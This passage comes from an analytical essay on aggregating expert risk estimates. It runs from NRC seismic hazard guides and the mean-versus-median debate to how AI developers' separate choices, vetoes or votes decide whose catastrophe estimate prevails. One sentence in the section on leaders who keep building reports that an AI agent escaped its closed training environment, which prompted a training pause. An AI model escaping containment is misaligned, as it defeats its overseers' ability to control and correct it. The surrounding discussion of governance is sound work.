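Budnitz and colleagues didn't expect experts to reach a consensus, and thought that no single interpretation of a complex question was correct. They told analysts to represent the whole informed technical community by giving the range of interpretations that the evidence could support and how much credibility each deserved. On the hardest questions, each expert on the panel evaluates all the competing positions, then advises a facilitator on what combined distribution would fairly represent the community. An expert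 with an unusual theory can still argue for it, but must also judge how much weight it should get. Independent reviewers watch the process while it is under way, because procedural mistakes are hard to find afterwards.

If the interaction goes well, the facilitator can give every panel member's evaluation equal weight. If equal weights would misrepresent the community, the facilitator can use unequal ones or, when the experts find fixed numbers artificial, describe the distribution more loosely. In their foreword to the report, the sponsors say they would rather reduce an outlier's weight than let one person's input drive the result through "stiff adherence" to equal weights.

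Suppose the facilitator of the panel of five reduced the weight on the highest estimate, 60%, from a fifth to a twentieth and shared the rest equally among the other four. The arithmetic mean would fall from 17.1% to 9.1%, and a government with a 10% threshold would no longer act.

A facilitator may wrongly treat someone as an outlier merely for disagreeing with everyone else. A fair picture of what a community believes also doesn't show that the community is right. The case against Expert 5 was stronger because his critics could compare his model with recordings of real earthquakes, including the 1988 earthquake at Saguenay, Quebec.

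The committee said its procedures would produce stable results. A National Academies review panel noted that the full version was costly and that almost nobody would use it except for major critical facilities.

### Two guides and two numbers

Regulatory Guide 1.165 (1997) called for designers to find the level of shaking that had a median probability of 1 in 100,000 of being exceeded in any year. The NRC's *Identification and Characterization of Seismic Sources and Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake* (1995), a draft of the guide, explains how staff reached this figure. For each of 29 plants with relatively recent designs, they used the Livermore results to find the median annual probability of shaking beyond the plant's design level. They then took the median of those 29 probabilities.

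The threshold was thus a median of medians. It was based on the idea that a new plant should be about as well protected as a typical recent one, which is only indirectly a judgment about how much earthquake risk society should accept. Staff considered the same number suitable for the EPRI curves, a position that would have been much harder to defend if the criterion had used means.

A threshold set this way changes with the statistic used. If the mean had been ten times the median at every site, the same 29 plants would have given a threshold of 1 in 10,000 for the mean, and new plants would have needed the same strength under either criterion. The choice would have mattered only at sites where experts disagreed more or less than usual. The draft partly allowed for this by letting applicants argue for a higher probability, with the gap between mean and median as one consideration.

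But the threshold also rises and falls with the estimates. The draft says to repeat the calculation if new methods or data significantly change the results for the 29 sites. If every estimate doubled, the permitted probability would double too, so the method couldn't show that all the existing plants were too weak. The NRC did later find that newer data pointed to a greater earthquake hazard at some eastern plants.

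The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.208, *A Performance-Based Approach to Define the Site-Specific Earthquake Ground Motion* (2007), instead sets a target mean annual probability of 1 in 100,000 that important structures and equipment begin to deform significantly and permanently, a stage that comes before failure. The earlier guide applied the same figure to shaking rather than damage.

A well-built plant often survives shaking beyond its design level, so that level can have a higher annual probability than the damage. Designers start with the shaking that has a mean probability of 1 in 10,000 of being exceeded in a year, and multiply it by

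design factor = 0.6 × A^0.8, or 1 if that is larger

where A is how many times stronger the 1-in-100,000 shaking is than the 1-in-10,000 shaking. (A different formula applies if A is above 4.2.) The guide assumes that plants meeting its other standards have less than about a 1% chance of unacceptable performance at the design level, and less than about 10% at one and a half times that level. If the chance of damage follows a lognormal curve through 1% and 10%, the results are:

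| A | Design factor | Mean annual probability of exceeding design level | Mean annual probability of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 8.6 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 4.6 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1.82 | 3.7 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |

The probability of damage is almost the same in every row, which was one of the guide's stated aims. Using the same probability of shaking at every site can't achieve this, because hazard curves are steeper at some sites than at others.

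When the NRC switched from the median to the mean, it also had to change the probability threshold for shaking. If it had kept 1 in 100,000, a plant at a site where the mean was 8.6 times the median and A was 3 would have needed to withstand shaking about 2.8 times as strong. The guide's reasons, though, are mostly about consistent performance, and it took the mean from an engineering standard that already used it. It also tells analysts to follow the 1997 committee's procedures as far as possible and to report the 5th, 16th, 50th, 84th and 95th percentiles alongside the mean, so readers can see how much the experts disagree.

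The change didn't immediately rule out the median, because NRC staff said they would continue to accept the 1997 guide as an alternative. The mean was still in use in 2026. Guidance that the NRC received that year from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, uses a mean frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year as a cut-off for the earthquakes that certain applicants must consider.

### The dispute of 2005

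Two years before the second guide, seismologists and engineers argued in print about which statistic to use. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer favoured choosing a fractile. McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, replied that the mean is always preferable when a decision requires a single figure. Cornell had served on the 1997 committee, and Abrahamson, McGuire and Toro had contributed to its report, so people who had agreed on how to collect judgments still disagreed about how to use them.

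A regulator who uses a fractile can choose the level of confidence directly. If the 85th percentile meets the target, so do at least 85% of the curves, by weight. The mean doesn't correspond to a fixed level of confidence, since it can fall at the 64th percentile at one site and the 88th at another. A fractile also doesn't depend on how extreme the highest curves are. If the top 21 curves at Savannah River had been ten times higher, the mean would have been about 5.5 times higher and the 85th percentile would not have moved.

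McGuire and colleagues argue that the mean fits modern interpretations of probability, as well as existing safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. This resembles the argument from total probability for using the arithmetic mean in decisions about AI. Means also have a practical advantage, because the means for separate hazards can be added to get the mean for all of them together. Suppose a plant faces two unrelated hazards, and experts give each an 80% chance of being negligible and a 20% chance of causing an accident with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000. The 75th percentile is zero for each hazard. But there is a 36% chance that at least one is not negligible, so the 75th percentile for the two together is 1 in 1,000. The means are 2 in 10,000 for each and 4 in 10,000 for both.

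McGuire and colleagues have the better case if the weights on the curves are meant seriously. An expert's 20-day interval should then get almost no weight, which corrects the mean without replacing it. A regulator who can't trust the weights has more reason to use a fractile, but no calculation shows whether to choose the 75th or the 95th.

### Evidence that AI forecasters lack

Seismologists can test many of their inputs. For example, they can use earthquake records to reject an estimate that Charleston has an earthquake above magnitude 5 every 20 days. Severe earthquakes in the eastern United States are so rare that the NRC considers a significant amount of expert judgment unavoidable, but the experts agree on much of the physics and can check their models against smaller, more frequent earthquakes. AI forecasters have no comparable series of small catastrophes, and they disagree about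 whether today's accidents and failed safety tests are early signs of a larger one.

They also have nothing comparable to the 29 plants. The government's 2% threshold depends on the costs and benefits of its measure, so the threshold stays the same whether the government uses a mean or a median. Changing the statistic can therefore reverse the decision.

The committee's approach would also be difficult to copy for AI because people disagree about who belongs to the informed technical community, whereas seismologists broadly agree on this. Choosing that community is one of the main disputes about AI. The seismic studies could use medians instead because the two sets were similar, partly because some of the same experts took part in both. For AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38% and the safety leaders' was 25%. Even allowing for the differences between the questions they answered, a government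 that switched to the median to limit the influence of a few extreme answers would still have to decide which group's median to use.

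## Whose estimate decides when each developer chooses for itself?

The NRC could choose between the mean and the median because it regulates every American nuclear plant. The companies building advanced AI are in several countries and have no common regulator, so nobody is in charge of combining their estimates. Their separate decisions still amount to an aggregation rule, which depends on who can go ahead alone and who can stop the others.

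### The most optimistic developer or the most pessimistic

Suppose five developers could each build the same AI system, and each will build it if they estimate the risk of catastrophe at below 1%. Their estimates match the imaginary panel's: 0.05%, 0.5%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Two of them build the system, and the other three can't prevent it. The outcome is the same as if one authority had considered only the lowest estimate, 0.05%. If any developer could veto the project, the highest estimate, 60%, would determine the outcome and nobody would build the system. Free choice therefore works like the lowest-estimate rule and a veto works like the highest-estimate rule, even if nobody would defend either rule as a way of weighing evidence.

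Adding a sixth developer could reduce the lowest estimate but could not raise it. As more companies become able to build the system, someone is more likely to build it, even if the average estimate of the risk stays the same.

Developers may also tolerate different amounts of risk. A company that puts the risk at 20% and would accept 25% goes ahead, while one that puts it at 1% and would accept only 0.28% holds back. The developer that decides for everyone is then the one whose estimate is lowest relative to the risk it would accept, which may not be the one with the lowest estimate.

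### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show that letting each party decide for itself leads to too much action, even if everyone means well. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. In a real case from 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and one landowner who expected little harm did. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

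Let p be the probability that any one agent wrongly judges a harmful project to be worthwhile. If N agents judge independently, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. With twenty developers, it is almost 99%.

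The group leans towards action even if no developer is biased or selfish. In the model used by Bostrom and colleagues, each agent's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero. But the project goes ahead if just one estimate is above zero, so the most favourable estimate decides. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

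A veto creates the opposite bias. If each of five members has a 20% chance of rejecting a worthwhile project, there is a 67% chance that someone blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution that the others consider good for the world.

### Shared evidence, competition and different values

AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of being wrong, but half the time they all share one judgement and otherwise they judge separately. Compared with always judging separately, the chance that at least one wrongly builds falls from 67% to 44%. But the chance that a majority is wrong rises from 6% to 13%, so shared errors make voting less reliable.

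Competition makes building more attractive to everyone. If it raised each developer's chance of going ahead from 20% to 40%, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 92%. One optimist can also bring in the rest, because once a rival is building the system, a cautious developer avoids much less risk by staying out and still loses the business. Growiec and Prettner expect similar pressure on firms that use advanced AI. A firm may want people to keep making its important decisions, but rivals that hand those decisions to AI could force it to do the same.

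The model also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the same common good. If developers have different values, the one that builds may have estimated the probability of catastrophe correctly but care more about the benefits or less about extinction. More evidence won't settle a disagreement about values. A vote could still restrain that developer, but the case for holding one would then rest more on fairness to the people at risk than on accuracy.

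### Remedies and their critics

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents become less willing to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. The most obvious first step is to share evidence before anyone acts. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting, which would give developers more shared evidence. But people can share evidence and still disagree, as the sceptics and the concerned group did in 2023.

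Developers can also correct for the curse without communicating, by each asking what it should believe if its own decision settles the matter. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of five developers has an 80% chance of judging correctly. A developer that judges the system safe should, on that evidence alone, be 80% confident. But its decision makes a difference only if the other four have all judged the system dangerous. In that case the odds that the system is safe are 4 × (1/4)^4, or 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%, so the developer should hold back.

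Bostrom and colleagues work out how much caution this requires when values and errors both follow bell curves with the same spread. An agent acting alone should go ahead if the project looks better than doing nothing. With four agents, each should go ahead only if it looks better by at least one standard deviation of the errors. They doubt that people could do such calculations reliably, so they also suggest that agents keep their own opinions but let someone else decide. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, though it would offer no protection if that person had poor judgement. More practical options are to obey existing laws, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go.

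American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The main objection is that many admirable people in history acted alone. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back too much. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse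 could have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) offers a better way to decide when the curse matters. A chemist who sends a doubtful drug to the next stage of testing does little harm, because later trials are meant to find side effects. The curse is more serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would involve all three. Few of the admired dissidents risked anything comparable to extinction by being wrong.

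### Leaders who expect danger and keep building

Some people who run AI companies think the risk is high. In Scribner's list, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, put it at about 20%. Both estimates are far above the 0.28% that Growiec and Prettner's baseline planner would accept, so underestimating the risk can't fully explain why their companies continue developing AI.

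Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues for building AI because stopping would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He thinks those benefits could include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He also hoped to get companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster.

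A developer choosing for itself should compare the risk if it takes part with the risk if it stays out. Suppose a company thinks the risk is 20% if it takes part and 22% if it leaves the work to less careful rivals. Taking part lowers the risk by two percentage points, so the company has a reason to continue even if it would never accept a 20% risk were the decision its alone. An authority able to stop every company would compare the 20% with the risk if nobody built the technology, and could reasonably stop them all.

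The argument is valid if the two estimates are right, but a company is poorly placed to judge them. Five companies might each believe they are more careful than average, but they can't all be right. A company that takes part may also speed up its rivals, which would raise the risk it hopes to reduce. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

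Companies can slow down alone for a while. In one case, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that many of the people building AI think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

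### The joint proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

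The statement is a request for the ability to slow down, and it leaves open whether to use that ability. CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) described it more strongly, as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The statement contains no probability of catastrophe, no threshold and no method for combining the signatories' estimates, which probably made it easier to sign. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both want the ability to slow down, but they may disagree about when to use it.

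OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, is a more specific proposal. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI, because this speeds up science and strengthens national security, while limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass a limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward this measure a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

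*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Someone would still have to work out what society's decision is when its members' estimates conflict.

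*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes limits on the amount of computation used in training, which a coalition led by the United States and China would verify by tracking AI chips. Inspectors can measure computation or perplexity much more easily than they can check an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. But whoever sets the limit still has to judge how dangerous a system at that limit would be, so people who disagree about the probability will also disagree about where to set the limit.

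The procedure for setting the limit would then decide whose estimate counts. Suppose five laboratories favour limits of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 on some scale of capability, and none will accept a limit stricter than the one it favours. If the agreement needs everyone's consent, the strictest possible limit is 30, the choice of the most optimistic laboratory. A majority vote would give 15. If laboratories could go past any level only with everyone's permission, the limit would be 10. As with Bewley's rule, the result depends on what happens by default.

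Laboratories might accept a stricter limit than they would choose for themselves if it also bound their rivals, which is OpenAI's argument for shared rules. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get all the leading developers to agree.

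### A vote, a veto or an appointed panel

The table compares procedures for deciding whether to build a system, assuming that everyone involved has an independent 20% chance of misjudging it.

| Procedure | Estimate that decides | Chance of building a dangerous system | Chance of building a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five developers decides alone | Lowest | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| Majority vote of the five | Median | 6% | 94% |
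| Any of the five can veto | Highest | 0.03% | 33% |
| One appointed person decides | That person's | 20% | 80% |
| Appointed panel of three votes | The panel's median | 10% | 90% |

A majority vote makes few mistakes of either kind, but its result depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues warn that some organisations may be unable to build a technology only because they thought it too dangerous to pursue. Suppose nine organisations put the risk at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and the four most worried never develop the ability to build. The median of all nine estimates is 2%, but if only the five organisations able to build can vote, the median is 0.5%. If the tolerable risk is 1%, excluding the other four changes the decision from not building to building. Concern about risk doesn't always keep people out of AI development, since Amodei was already working on AI risks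 before he helped found Anthropic.

Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe don't run an AI company, which is a moral reason to let more people vote. One reason to restrict the vote is that a developer might take part while intending to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair to let such a developer influence others who have agreed to be bound by the vote.

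An appointed panel could include people with no financial interest in building. Instead of voting, it could average its members' probabilities and compare the arithmetic mean with the threshold. Whoever appoints the panel therefore has to choose both its members and its rule for combining their estimates. The panel also needs authority over every capable developer, because any developer outside its authority could still build based on its own estimate.

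A veto is much better at preventing disasters than a majority vote, but it blocks two-thirds of safe systems. Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how likely a system is to be dangerous. Suppose building a safe system brings a benefit of 1 and building a dangerous one causes a loss of 200. With the error rates in the table, the veto has the better average result if the chance of danger is above about 5%, and the majority vote does if it is lower. A developer who puts that chance at 1% should therefore prefer the vote and one who puts it at 20% should prefer the veto, so developers who disagree about the risk will also have reason to disagree about which rule to use.
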